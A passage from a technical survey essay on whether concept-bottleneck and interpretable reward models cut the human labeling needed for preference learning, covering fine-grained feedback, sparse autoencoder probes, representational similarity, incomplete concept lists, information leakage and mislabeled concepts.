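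*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) collected reasons along with judgments. Annotators read two long answers about a document, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and ticked reasons from a list of 39. Including the choice of the better answer, this took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for the choice alone. Annotators made about ten highlights and 40 ticks per pair but needed only 36 more seconds, so they must have done most of this work while reading. Since collecting the reasons took 9 percent longer, it would save time overall if an opaque model needed over 9 percent more pairs.

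The reasons also improved the trained model. Llama-3.1-8B rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it to prefer each revision to the version before it. With human judges, the fine-tuned model had an Elo rating (a score based on wins in direct comparisons) of 1,634, against 1,465 for a model fine-tuned on the plain choices. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the first model would beat the second about 73 percent of the time. But the evidence is thin, because the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points.

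These labels would be harder to use in a concept bottleneck, because different annotators almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. An unticked reason may mean that the problem was absent or that nobody marked it, and a bottleneck has to learn the difference. The saving therefore applies to feature-level feedback, not to concept bottlenecks.

Structure can also make the preference label more accurate. *DxHF* (2025) tested a display that breaks long answers into individual claims and links similar ones. With 160 participants, the display improved feedback accuracy by 5 percent on average but added 18 seconds to each judgment.

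The best evidence that concept labels can save at least as much work as they take on a single task comes from an older paper, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). Workers marked three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The same group of workers separately gave plain preferences. Each job took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. In that time, a worker could mark the errors in one answer or compare four answers with one another, which gives six pairs.

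Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each of three kinds of error and added up the rewards with adjustable weights. Although the detailed feedback covered only a quarter as many answers, the language model trained with it did better on all three kinds of error than the one trained on preferences. This is close to the comparison that the break-even condition requires, because the human time per question was equal. But the evaluation focused on the same kinds of error that the workers had marked, so the concepts matched the test. The workers also marked where each error was, so part of the gain may come from the locations rather than the concept labels.

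### Getting by with fewer concept labels

Developers can also reduce the cost by labeling concepts on only some of the pairs. Suppose there are ten concepts and each label costs a fifth as much as a preference. If every pair is labeled, the concept model is cheaper only when an opaque model would need more than 3 times as many pairs. If a tenth of the pairs are labeled, that threshold falls to 1.2 times. This helps only if so few labels teach the concepts well enough.

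Laguna and colleagues studied this with reward models for language, using UltraFeedback, a collection of about 64,000 prompts with four answers each. GPT-4o scored each pair of answers from 0 to 1 on each of ten concepts, with 0 meaning that the first answer was clearly better. The reward model's input was Llama-2 7B's internal representations of the answers. Laguna and colleagues chose this older model because it was released before UltraFeedback and so could not have been trained on it.

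In each round, the program picked the combinations of pair and concept to label next. Laguna and colleagues compared four ways of picking:

- at random
- by how uncertain the model was about the difference between the two answers on a concept
- by how much the concept influenced the reward, plus a small allowance for uncertainty
- by expected information gain, the measure that active learners use to choose preference questions

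Over five runs with different random seeds, information gain raised concept accuracy fastest, followed by the influence score. Uncertainty alone made little difference. Preference predictions were about equally accurate under all four methods.

The experiment therefore shows a saving in concept labels but not in preference labels, and neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a reward model without concepts, which would be needed to detect a saving in preference labels. No person labeled the concepts or the preferences. GPT-4o scored the concepts, and Laguna and colleagues calculated each preference label as a weighted sum of those scores. The ten concepts therefore fully determined the preferences, which is ideal for a concept model. Even so, learning the concepts faster did not make the predicted preferences more accurate, possibly because errors on separate concepts cancel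 in the sum. The additional concept accuracy made the model easier to interpret but did not replace any preference labels.

In their appendices, Laguna and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B, but additional concept labels brought little or no improvement under any of the four methods. They suspect that this newer model's training data already included UltraFeedback.

Ye, Milani and colleagues (2025), in *LICORICE*, report much larger savings for programs that learn to play simple games. The program looks at the screen, estimates concepts such as the position of a key or an opponent, and chooses its move from those concepts alone. Earlier training methods assumed a concept label for every screen the program encountered. LICORICE reduces this number in three ways:

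1. It alternates between learning the concepts and learning to play, so the labels cover situations that a better player reaches.
2. It keeps only a random sample of the screens, because successive screens are nearly identical.
3. It trains several concept models and requests labels where they disagree most.

This table gives the number of labels used. Ye and colleagues count a screen with all its concepts as one label, so the third column multiplies the two before it. Rewards are percentages of the reward a program earns when trained directly on the true concepts.

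| Game | Labeled screens | Concepts per screen | Individual answers | Reward with exact labels | Reward with GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 100% | 6% |
| Fetching a key and opening a door | 300 | 12 | 3,600 | 99% | 83% |
| Avoiding moving obstacles | 300 | 11 | 3,300 | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing (Atari) | 3,000 | 8 | 24,000 | 100% | 22% |
| Pong (Atari) | 5,000 | 7 | 35,000 | 100% | 13% |

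The method with unlimited labels used between 1 million and 15 million of them to reach about the same reward. Ye and colleagues also tried three simpler ways of choosing which screens to label within the small budget: the first screens the program saw, random screens, and the screens with the most disagreement, but only at the start of training. The best of these reached 36 percent of the maximum reward on the pole task, but two of them did about as well as LICORICE on the obstacle task.

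All of these methods use concepts, so the comparison had no opaque player. The games supplied the rewards automatically, so there were no preference labels to save. The "human" labels came from the games' code or memory, so they were rarely or never wrong and were unaffected by fatigue. LICORICE is strong evidence that concept learning had been using far more labels than it needed, but it can't show whether concepts reduce the total amount of human feedback.

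In Pong, the program also needed more labeled screens to learn accurate concepts than to play well. With 1,000 screens, it earned 99 percent of the maximum reward but got 65 percent of the concept values wrong. Some of these errors were probably near misses, since each concept has at least 88 possible values and only an exact match counts. Reducing the error to 24 percent took 5,000 screens. A developer who only wants a program that wins could have stopped at 1,000, since the other 4,000 are needed only if people will rely on the concepts.

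### Concept labels from a model

Most developers avoid the price of human concept labels by having models produce them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that GPT models generated most of the scores in UltraFeedback and Prometheus, two large datasets with detailed ratings, and that HelpSteer2 is one of the few high-quality datasets rated by people. A model's judgment costs less than a cent, so ten concept labels add less than ten cents to a preference label that costs a dollar.

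Using a model to supply the concept labels makes the break-even condition easy to meet, but a model could supply the preference labels too, and then the opaque model would need no human labels either. Concepts keep an advantage only where the labeling model judges single properties more reliably than it judges what people want overall.

The last column of the LICORICE table shows how uneven that reliability can be. GPT-4o's labels worked fairly well on two small grids and failed in the other three games. For instance, it could read the cart's position from the screen but not its speed, which requires comparing several images. More labels did not help in boxing, where the reward fell from 34 to 22 percent as the number of labeled screens rose from 1,000 to 3,000. Ye, Milani and colleagues were more optimistic in an earlier workshop version, *Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning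 with Limited to No Human Labels*, which described such labels as coming "at minimal cost to performance". GPT-4o is now an old model, and current ones would presumably read these screens better.

A mixture of model and human labels looks more promising. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) starts from the internal representations of a model trained on images and adds human concept labels for 340 images. A statistical method called a Gaussian process then spreads each label to images with similar representations. It also estimates how uncertain each concept is, which helps in choosing what to label next. This table compares concept accuracy, measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false detections. The 340 images made up between 0.7 and 7 percent of the training data.

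| Images | Best method with model labels only | 340 images with human labels | Ordinary bottleneck, all images labeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated objects | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The third column shows results using the image model CLIP. The gain is large except on birds, where the best method with model labels was already good. On the faces, a method that relied on model labels got an F1 of 0.99 for the final decision but 0.58 for the concepts, so a developer who checked only the decisions would not have noticed that many of the concepts were wrong.

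Counting images again understates the work, because labeling all 112 attributes of 340 bird images takes 38,080 answers. A reward model with ten concepts would need only 3,400 answers for 340 pairs. If each answer costs a fifth as much as a preference label, concept labeling would save money only if it replaced more than 680 preference labels. Debole and colleagues worked with images and existing annotations, so it is still unknown whether 340 pairs would be enough for a concept like truthfulness, which is much harder to judge than the color of a wing.

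## Whether the gain comes from readable concepts or from good representations

Debole and colleagues could spread human labels from 340 images to the rest because a pretrained model already gave similar images similar representations. Those representations had no named concepts, which suggests another explanation for the reductions in human feedback that people credit to concepts. A few labels may be enough whenever a model's representation already separates what matters from what doesn't, whether or not anyone can read it. Qwen3-8B, which matched a trained reward model without using any preference pairs, may be an example. If this explanation is right, a developer with a limited budget should look for a better pretrained model before paying for concept labels.

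### The same information with and without names

Suppose a reward model scores answers on truthfulness and length, with weights of 2 and 1. A developer can replace the two scores with their sum and their difference, which contain the same information but don't correspond to anything people have a word for. With suitable weights, the rewards stay the same:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
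| Truthfulness | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Length | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reward from the named scores | 2.0 | 1.7 | |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Difference | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward from the mixed scores | 2.0 | 1.7 | |

An ordinary regression trained on the same preference labels makes identical predictions from either pair of scores, so readability alone doesn't reduce the number of labels it needs. The argument that ten weights take fewer labels to fit than 4,096 applies equally to ten unnamed numbers.

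Names can still help a learner that favors rewards with few nonzero weights. If a user cares only about truthfulness, the reward needs one nonzero weight in the named version and two in the mixed version. People can also use the names directly, for instance by telling the system to ignore length. With the mixed scores, they would have to ask for equal weights on the sum and the difference, which hardly anyone would think to do.

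A fair test of readability would train two reward models on the same preference labels, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same number of dimensions. The dimensions of one model would be mixed so that they no longer matched named concepts. In another version, people would use the names to say which concepts matter, and the researchers would count the time this took. None of the experiments below does all of this, though some test parts of it.

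### Autoencoder features against ordinary probes

The broadest evidence comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) gathered 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used the language model Gemma-2-9B. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe directly on its activity, including logistic regression and regression on principal components, which are the unnamed directions in which the activity varies most. They trained other probes on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. Because each feature is supposed to represent one concept, they expected these probes to do well when labels were scarce.

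A new kind of probe can be useful even if it works best on only a few tasks, as long as people can tell in advance which ones. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore simulated a practitioner who tries several probes on each task, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and tests it on new data. They compared a practitioner with only ordinary probes to one who also had autoencoder probes.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the second practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried 20 training-set sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples and found no meaningful average improvement at any of them. They also found none when one class was much rarer than the other. To test noisy labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels. This also corrupted the validation data, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly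 with logistic regression and again found no average gain.

The autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one task, the probe had to recognize the phrase "living room", first in English and then in French. A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" separated the English examples almost perfectly (0.99, where 0.5 is chance) but scored only 0.64 on the French ones. It responded to the English phrase but not to the French translation, so it was closer to a detector for two English words than for the general concept its description suggested.

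Automatically written feature descriptions can also be wrong. One feature identified texts about Italy with a score of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a person choosing features by description would have passed over it.

These experiments mostly test whether autoencoder features make better inputs, because the probes' features were selected using labeled examples, not the features' descriptions. In a smaller experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues had the language model o1 rank eight features per task by relevance, based on their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while a third task needed all eight. The gains were small compared with the losses caused by the shift, but they came from the descriptions and required no additional labels.

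Readable features had a clearer advantage on a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single feature that responds to ungrammatical text agreed with the vote more often than logistic regression did, even though both had used the original labels. A classifier with only one feature is probably less able to learn the annotators' mistakes. Over all the sentences, however, the two were about equally accurate, and logistic regression also helped the researchers find many of the bad labels.

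### Later tests and newer autoencoders

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six common measures of autoencoder quality and found that the one built on these 113 tasks was the most reliable. When the measure was repeated with different random seeds, an accuracy of 80 percent varied by only about 0.2 percentage points. On another measure, targeted probe perturbation, autoencoders scored worse the longer they had trained. The audit makes the earlier result more credible, but it compares autoencoders with one another and doesn't repeat the comparison with ordinary probes.

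Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activity built from known features, so he could check whether they had found those features. Probes using 16 autoencoder features detected individual true features with over 99 percent accuracy for almost every autoencoder. But the directions the autoencoders had learned matched the true ones only moderately, with an average similarity of 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. With labels, a probe can therefore detect a concept from features that don't correspond to it exactly. Chanin also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features did as well as trained autoencoders on this kind of test.

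Newer autoencoders use scarce labels better than older ones. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several designs on the activity of Qwen3.5-9B. The older designs encode one token at a time, while the new ones encode the average activity over a passage. Among the new designs, Mean-Chunk reconstructs that average and Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighboring passage. The researchers then sorted scientific papers into eight fields, using between 1 and 256 labeled papers per field. Cross-Chunk did best across this range and correctly classified 82.9 percent of papers from later years. The study compared only autoencoders with each other, so it doesn't show that Cross-Chunk would beat a probe on Qwen's original activity.

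The same study gives some evidence that features can become more readable without becoming more useful. A judge examined random features and found that 34.8 percent of those from Mean-Chunk had a stable meaning beyond surface details such as punctuation, compared with 17.2 percent of those from BatchTopK, an older design. Wang and colleagues also assigned each later paper to the most common field among the ten most similar earlier papers. These assignments were correct 73.6 percent of the time with Mean-Chunk and 74.5 percent with BatchTopK, so doubling the share of meaningful features did not improve this kind of classification. Cross-Chunk reached 77.4 percent, probably because predicting a neighboring passage rewards information about the passage's subject.

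### Reward models built on autoencoder features

Probe tasks have definite answers, while preferences may depend on many properties at once. Two reward models use autoencoder features to predict preferences, and their results look more favorable at first.

In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 preference pairs for each of three tasks. They ran the preferred and rejected answers through Gemma-2-9B and looked for autoencoder features that were active more often in one group than in the other. They kept 128 features from each side. Each feature has a direction in the model's internal activity, and SparseRM measures how far an answer's representation points in each of the 256 directions. A small network turns these measurements into a reward. The network has 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the reward models that Liu and colleagues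 fine-tuned on the same data. SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets.

The researchers also trained the small network on other inputs from the same pretrained model. These are the shares of preferences it predicted correctly:

| Input to the small network | General safety (%) | Resistance to attacks (%) | Truthfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
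| Activity of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| The model's full internal activity | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The method in the last row uses no autoencoder and is at least as accurate as SparseRM on every task. With 1,000 pairs, the good results therefore came mostly from what Gemma already represented. Directions chosen with the autoencoder beat random ones by 1.4 to 2.9 points. But the activity of the selected features, which is the easiest of these inputs to interpret, did only about as well on average as random directions.

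Liu and colleagues also used the reward models to filter training data for a language model. The language model trained with SparseRM scored 79.9 percent on general safety, against 78.7 percent for the one whose reward model used the full activity. SparseRM also led on the other tasks, by smaller margins. Liu and colleagues argue that measurements along the selected directions change less between the reward model's training data and the answers that the language model generates. This would be a benefit if it held up, but the 1.2-point gap on general safety is within the sampling error of about 1.3 points for a score near 80 percent on 1,000 test examples. SparseRM also selects its directions by counting, so nobody has to know what they mean.

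Zhang and colleagues, whose reward is a weighted sum of autoencoder features, used 80,000 preference pairs. Their best version scored 73.6 percent on RewardBench2, compared with 71.8 percent for an opaque model from the team that assembled those pairs. A readable reward model can therefore be as accurate as an opaque one, but this comparison doesn't measure whether it needs fewer labels.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. They credit the difference to the structured, interpretable features. But the autoencoder had already learned from about a billion tokens of text before training on preferences, so the two versions differ in pretraining as well as readability. Testing a pretrained layer of the same size without readable features would separate the two effects.

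The choice of base model made an even larger difference. The best version used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while versions built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama reached at most 64.2 percent, even with autoencoder features. GPT-4o named the features only after training, so the names did not reduce the number of labels used, which was 80,000. They may still help a developer steer the reward by changing a feature's weight.

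### Similarity to human judgments

A representation can also resemble human thinking without having any named parts. Researchers measure this resemblance by asking people how similar things are, for example whether a picture of a dog is more like a cat or a car. They then check how often distances in the model's representation match people's answers.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out what this similarity should do for learning. A teacher tells a student about a new object by answering such questions, but the student's own representation disagrees with the teacher's on a share ε of them. The number of answers the student needs is at least on the order of

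d·log(n) / (1 − H(ε)),

where d is the number of dimensions, n is the number of objects both already know, and H is the entropy in bits. If they disagree on 10 percent of questions, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement, and at 30 percent about 8.4 times as many. At 50 percent the answers are useless. If they disagree on 90 percent, the factor falls back to 1.9, because a student who knows this can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, with the best learning at very high and very low similarity.

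Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image-recognition models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They measured how well each model's representation supported learning 100 new categories from 1 to 80 labeled images per category. Models with high or low similarity to people did better than those in between, even after the researchers accounted for the models' accuracy on their original task. This U-shaped relationship explained about 20 percent of the variation in accuracy when models learned from one image per category. All the models in the BEiT family, for example, were very unlike people but learned well from few images.

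The data fit the theory less closely than the shared U shape suggests. The statistical test measured each model's distance from the average similarity, which may not be the point of 50 percent disagreement where the theory predicts the minimum. Still, some models with low similarity learn well, so a representation doesn't have to resemble human judgments to support learning from few labels.

Similarity to people is also different from readability. Replacing truthfulness and length with their sum and difference stretches every distance by the same factor, so comparisons between distances come out as before and the measured similarity to people doesn't change. But the new dimensions no longer match concepts we have names for. A system that represented texts only by their length would be perfectly readable, but it would represent a threat and a compliment of equal length identically.

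*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) reports an experiment that includes almost exactly this case. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness, and other people rated how similar the actions were. A simple learning program received only a table of similarities between actions, with no named features. It chose among 25 of the actions for 1,000 rounds and received a noisy version of the human rating after each choice. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 actions without further feedback.

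The similarity tables came from 20 language models. On nine of the ten qualities, programs whose tables were more like the human one chose better among the new actions, with correlations from 0.23 for enjoyability to 0.63 for morality. On the tenth, how difficult an action is, a more human-like table brought no significant improvement on new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities. Perhaps people also paid little attention to effort when they judged how alike two actions were, in which case the human table would contain little information about difficulty.

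As a control, the researchers made a table based only on the length of each description and added a task in which longer descriptions earned higher rewards. The table below gives the average reward per choice:

| Similarity table | What the program had to learn | Actions with feedback | New actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Text length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
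| Human judgments | Text length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Text length | Text length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

Text length is an easily readable feature, but it was nearly useless for learning morality. It helped with learning to prefer long descriptions, at least on the actions with feedback. On new actions, it did slightly worse than the table of human similarity judgments even at this task, which Wynn and colleagues attribute to a few unlucky splits of the 50 actions. A representation helps when it places things with similar rewards close together, and human similarity judgments do this for many human values but not for every goal.

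A simulated version of this experiment produced no U-shaped curve. As the researchers corrupted the program's similarities between actions, its choices got steadily worse, until it did worse than a program that treated every action as unrelated to the others. Random corruption destroys information, while an image model that differs from people may organize its information in another useful way.

Human similarity judgments also take a lot of work to collect. Wynn and colleagues collected 28,000 of them, whereas rating all 50 actions on one quality took 1,000 judgments. Researchers using the human table directly would have to reuse it for dozens of values before it saved any work. The language models' tables required no new judgments, which makes pretrained representations attractive even though the closest table had a correlation of only 0.40 with the human one.

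### A few dimensions without names

If the label count depends on the number of dimensions and on how well they fit the task, a developer could try to learn a small set of dimensions directly from many people's preferences. The reward for user u would be

r = w_u·z,

where z is a list of, say, ten numbers computed for each answer in the same way for everyone, and w_u contains that user's ten weights. The developer would learn z from the pooled preference labels of many users and then keep it fixed. A new user's preference labels would have to determine only ten weights, just as in a concept model with ten concepts.

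This design needs no concept labels, but the developer can't ask a new user for the weights in words. Preference labels don't show what each of the ten numbers means, because any invertible mixture of the numbers fits the labels equally well once the weights change to match. A user who wants short answers has to show that through a series of choices, while a user of the concept model could ask for them in one sentence.

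The dimensions would also reflect how the earlier users differed. If they all valued truthfulness and politeness in the same proportion, a single dimension could represent both. No setting would then fit a new user who wanted blunt but truthful answers, and more feedback from that user would not create one while z stayed fixed. Separate concept labels for truthfulness and politeness would have kept the two apart, if some answers in the data had one quality without the other.

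## What happens when the concept list is incomplete or wrong

Named concepts can fail in the same way as a fixed set of unnamed dimensions, because no choice of weights can express a property that isn't on the list.

### A ceiling that more labels cannot lift

Suppose a reward model scores medical answers on truthfulness, readability and length. Two answers about chest pain get the same scores on all three, but only answer A tells the reader to call an ambulance, and nine out of ten annotators prefer it. The difference in reward is

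r(A) − r(B) = w₁·0 + w₂·0 + w₃·0 = 0,

so the model predicts an even split whatever the weights are. Its average penalty stays at 0.69 per label however many comparisons people make, while a model that took the warning into account could get down to 0.33. If a fifth of all comparisons are like this one, the omission costs 8 points of accuracy, because the model gets half of them right instead of 90 percent.

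Choosing questions more carefully doesn't help either, because an active learner skips pairs on which all its estimates agree. A developer would do better to have several people label pairs that the model scores as equal. If those people keep agreeing, the list is missing a concept.

A missing property can do more damage when it often occurs with a listed one. Suppose the list includes length but not ambulance warnings, and most training answers with a warning are also long. Fitting the model then raises the weight of length to account for the warning. More labels make the estimate of this wrong weight more precise, and the model still favors long answers that contain no warning.

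*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines a concept list as complete when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Here Y is the decision, X is the whole input, C is the true values of the concepts, and I(Y; X | C) is the information, in bits, that X adds about Y once C is known. For the chest-pain pair, knowing the listed concepts leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which answer wins, while knowing the full answers leaves 0.47 bits, so the list misses 0.53 bits.

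Few real concept lists are complete, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every property that a later task will need. Espinosa Zarlenga tested the effect of a shorter list on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, with 22 concepts instead of the usual 112. A strict bottleneck, which predicts from the listed concepts alone, named the right species in 47.6 percent of photographs, while a model that could also use 500 unnamed numbers reached 73.3 percent.

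### Adding an unnamed channel

Those 500 numbers are one of two ways around the ceiling. In a reward model, the same design would be

r = w·c + v·z,

where c holds the concept scores and z is a list of numbers that training can use for anything the concepts miss. In the chest-pain example, z could come to represent the warning without anyone having thought of it.

The unnamed channel reduces the saving in preference labels that concepts were supposed to bring. Adding 500 unnamed numbers to ten concepts raises the number of weights to fit from ten to 510, which could take about 50 times as many labels. The channel also makes the score harder to interpret, because a developer can still see how much truthfulness contributed but not what the unnamed part of the reward represents.

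Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict bottleneck with an incomplete list doesn't fully explain the task either, and is much less accurate. The model with the unnamed channel also seemed to use its concepts sensibly. For each species, about 4.3 of the five largest concept weights were the same as in the strict model, close to the overlap of 4.5 between two strict models trained from different random starts. The overlap was only 2.0 without an additional training objective that penalizes errors made after every concept has been set to its true value. But this comparison covers only the largest weights, and the 500 unnamed numbers must together matter a great deal, since accuracy was almost 26 points higher with them.

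An unnamed channel can also make a correct edit harmful. Suppose truthfulness has a weight of 2, and a model gives a correct answer full of formulas a truthfulness score of 0.4 when it should be 0.9. Training may have compensated by adding 1.0 to answers with formulas through the unnamed channel. The reward is then 2 × 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.8, which matches the correct reward of 2 × 0.9. If an expert corrects the truthfulness score to 0.9, the reward rises to 2.8, which is 1.0 too high.

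Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that such harm has no upper limit, even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for a harmless channel. Those conditions are that the channel holds all the relevant information the concepts miss, and that information about each concept stays in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues also found that training with every concept corrected doesn't reliably protect a model when a person corrects only a few, which is what people usually do. Combining that training with a penalty for any single correction that increases the error greatly reduced the harm without reducing accuracy. An unnamed channel is therefore a reasonable way to recover accuracy, but a developer who expects people to edit the concepts has to train the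 model for those edits.

### Information that leaks through concept scores

A model can also get around the ceiling without a separate channel. Concept scores are usually decimals, and small differences between them can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. If training on preferences also adjusts the concept scores, "truthfulness" might settle at 0.83 for truthful answers with an ambulance warning and 0.80 for those without one. Researchers call this leakage. The design still looks like a strict bottleneck, even though the scores no longer mean quite what their names suggest.

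One way to measure leakage is by accuracy. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which a model beats the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. Another measure compares information directly. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the formula for a single concept as

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)),

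where ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value, y is the decision and H(y) is the uncertainty about the decision. If that uncertainty is 1 bit, and the true concept provides 0.20 bits about the decision while the predicted one provides 0.25, the leakage is 0.05.

A low concept-task leakage value doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts to make decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found leakage of 0.052 in an ordinary bottleneck and 0.108 in a probabilistic version, each trained once. A design that predicts the decision directly from the image had the lowest value, 0.002, because its decision didn't depend on the concept scores.

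The most thorough measurements come from the bird photographs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained classifiers to name the species from only the attributes that a worker had marked for each photograph. The best one was right 37.5 percent of the time. Models that looked at the photographs and learned the same attributes did much better:

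| Model | Species accuracy (%) | Accuracy from its concept scores alone (%) | Accuracy from scores rounded to yes or no (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding model | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The concept embedding model decides using a list of numbers behind each concept score, so about 15 points of its accuracy come from information that the visible scores don't contain. In the ordinary bottleneck, nearly all the information is in the scores, but they contain more than the attributes they are named after. Some of this extra information may be legitimate. A photograph shows the exact shade of a red wing, while the attribute label records only that the wing is red. A single worker also labeled each photograph and sometimes made mistakes. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5 percent as a reference point instead of a strict limit.

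They traced much of the leaked information to parts of the photograph that the concept doesn't describe. The test used Koh and colleagues' majority-vote labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species. When each concept score could draw on the whole photograph, the scores identified 72 percent of species. When each score had to come from a patch 33 pixels wide, they identified 43 percent, while concept accuracy fell only from 95.8 to 90.4 percent. Training the restricted model on species as well as concepts raised species identification from 43 to 55 percent but reduced concept accuracy to 70.6 percent.

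Majority-vote labels encourage this shortcut. A model that identifies a species from its head can predict the usual wing and tail without using those parts of the image, and its predictions will match the labels even if the tail is out of view. About 18 percent of the labels differ from what workers marked in the individual photographs. In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to. The concept embedding model's score for that concept fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, though its choice of species changed in 19 percent of cases. Someone reading the scores would have assumed that the part was still visible.

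These findings make the results on bird photographs weaker evidence for concept structure, since a bottleneck can match an ordinary network on those photographs without relying on the named attributes. They don't affect the result for knee x-rays, which the audit didn't cover. A reward model could develop the same problem if, for example, annotators tended to label confident answers as truthful. Its truthfulness score might then partly measure confidence, and checking it against more labels from the same annotators would not reveal the error.

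### When the concept labels are wrong

Even a complete list is of limited use if people label the concepts inaccurately. If each label is wrong 10 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a pair with ten concept labels has only a 35 percent chance of having them all right. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that wrong concept labels reduced performance by as much as 25 percent. They point out that ordinary training can also make good labels wrong, for example by cropping a labeled tail out of a photograph.

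Concept Preference Optimization, a remedy for wrong concept labels, assumes only that the given label is better than the model's own guess, not that it is correct. During training, the method draws a guess for each concept from the model's current probabilities and pushes the model toward the label only if the guess differs from it. If the model gives the label probability p, standard training pushes with a strength of 1 − p, while this method pushes with an average strength of (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

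Penaloza and colleagues proved that wrong labels distort each training step less under the new method than in standard training. But the proof covers only the absolute size of the distortion, and correct labels also have less effect under the new method. Once a model is fairly accurate, wrong labels can even gain influence relative to correct ones. If the model gives a correct label a probability of 0.9 and a wrong label a probability of 0.1, the correct label has a push of 0.01 and the wrong one 0.81. That is a ratio of 81 to 1 in favor of the wrong label, compared with 9 to 1 in standard training. The trained models' performance is better evidence for the method.

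In one experiment, the researchers replaced some labels with related ones, such as "brown wings" instead of "red wings". The table shows the results for ordinary bottleneck models on the bird photographs. The last two columns show how well the concept scores distinguish photographs with an attribute from those without it (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

| Chance of altering a group of related labels | Species accuracy, standard (%) | Species accuracy, new method (%) | Concept quality, standard | Concept quality, new method |
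|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 75.3 | 80.0 | 0.937 | 0.952 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 79.6 | 0.914 | 0.941 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 79.3 | 0.851 | 0.893 |
| 30% | 68.1 | 78.4 | 0.757 | 0.804 |
| 40% | 68.2 | 78.0 | 0.652 | 0.695 |

At the highest error rate, species accuracy fell by only 2 points with the new method, compared with about 7 with standard training. Concept quality, however, fell almost as much as it did with standard training. The model still classified 78 percent of species correctly using concept scores that no longer reliably indicated the attributes, so those scores must have carried other information about the species. The method is useful to a developer who needs accurate decisions, but it can't restore the meaning of badly labeled concepts.

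These errors were random, and every species label was correct. Real annotators may all make the same mistake, which is harder to detect because their labels agree. One experiment came closer to real conditions by adding more errors where workers had been less sure of their labels. Species accuracy was 79.3 percent with the new method and 73.3 percent with standard training.

### New criteria during training

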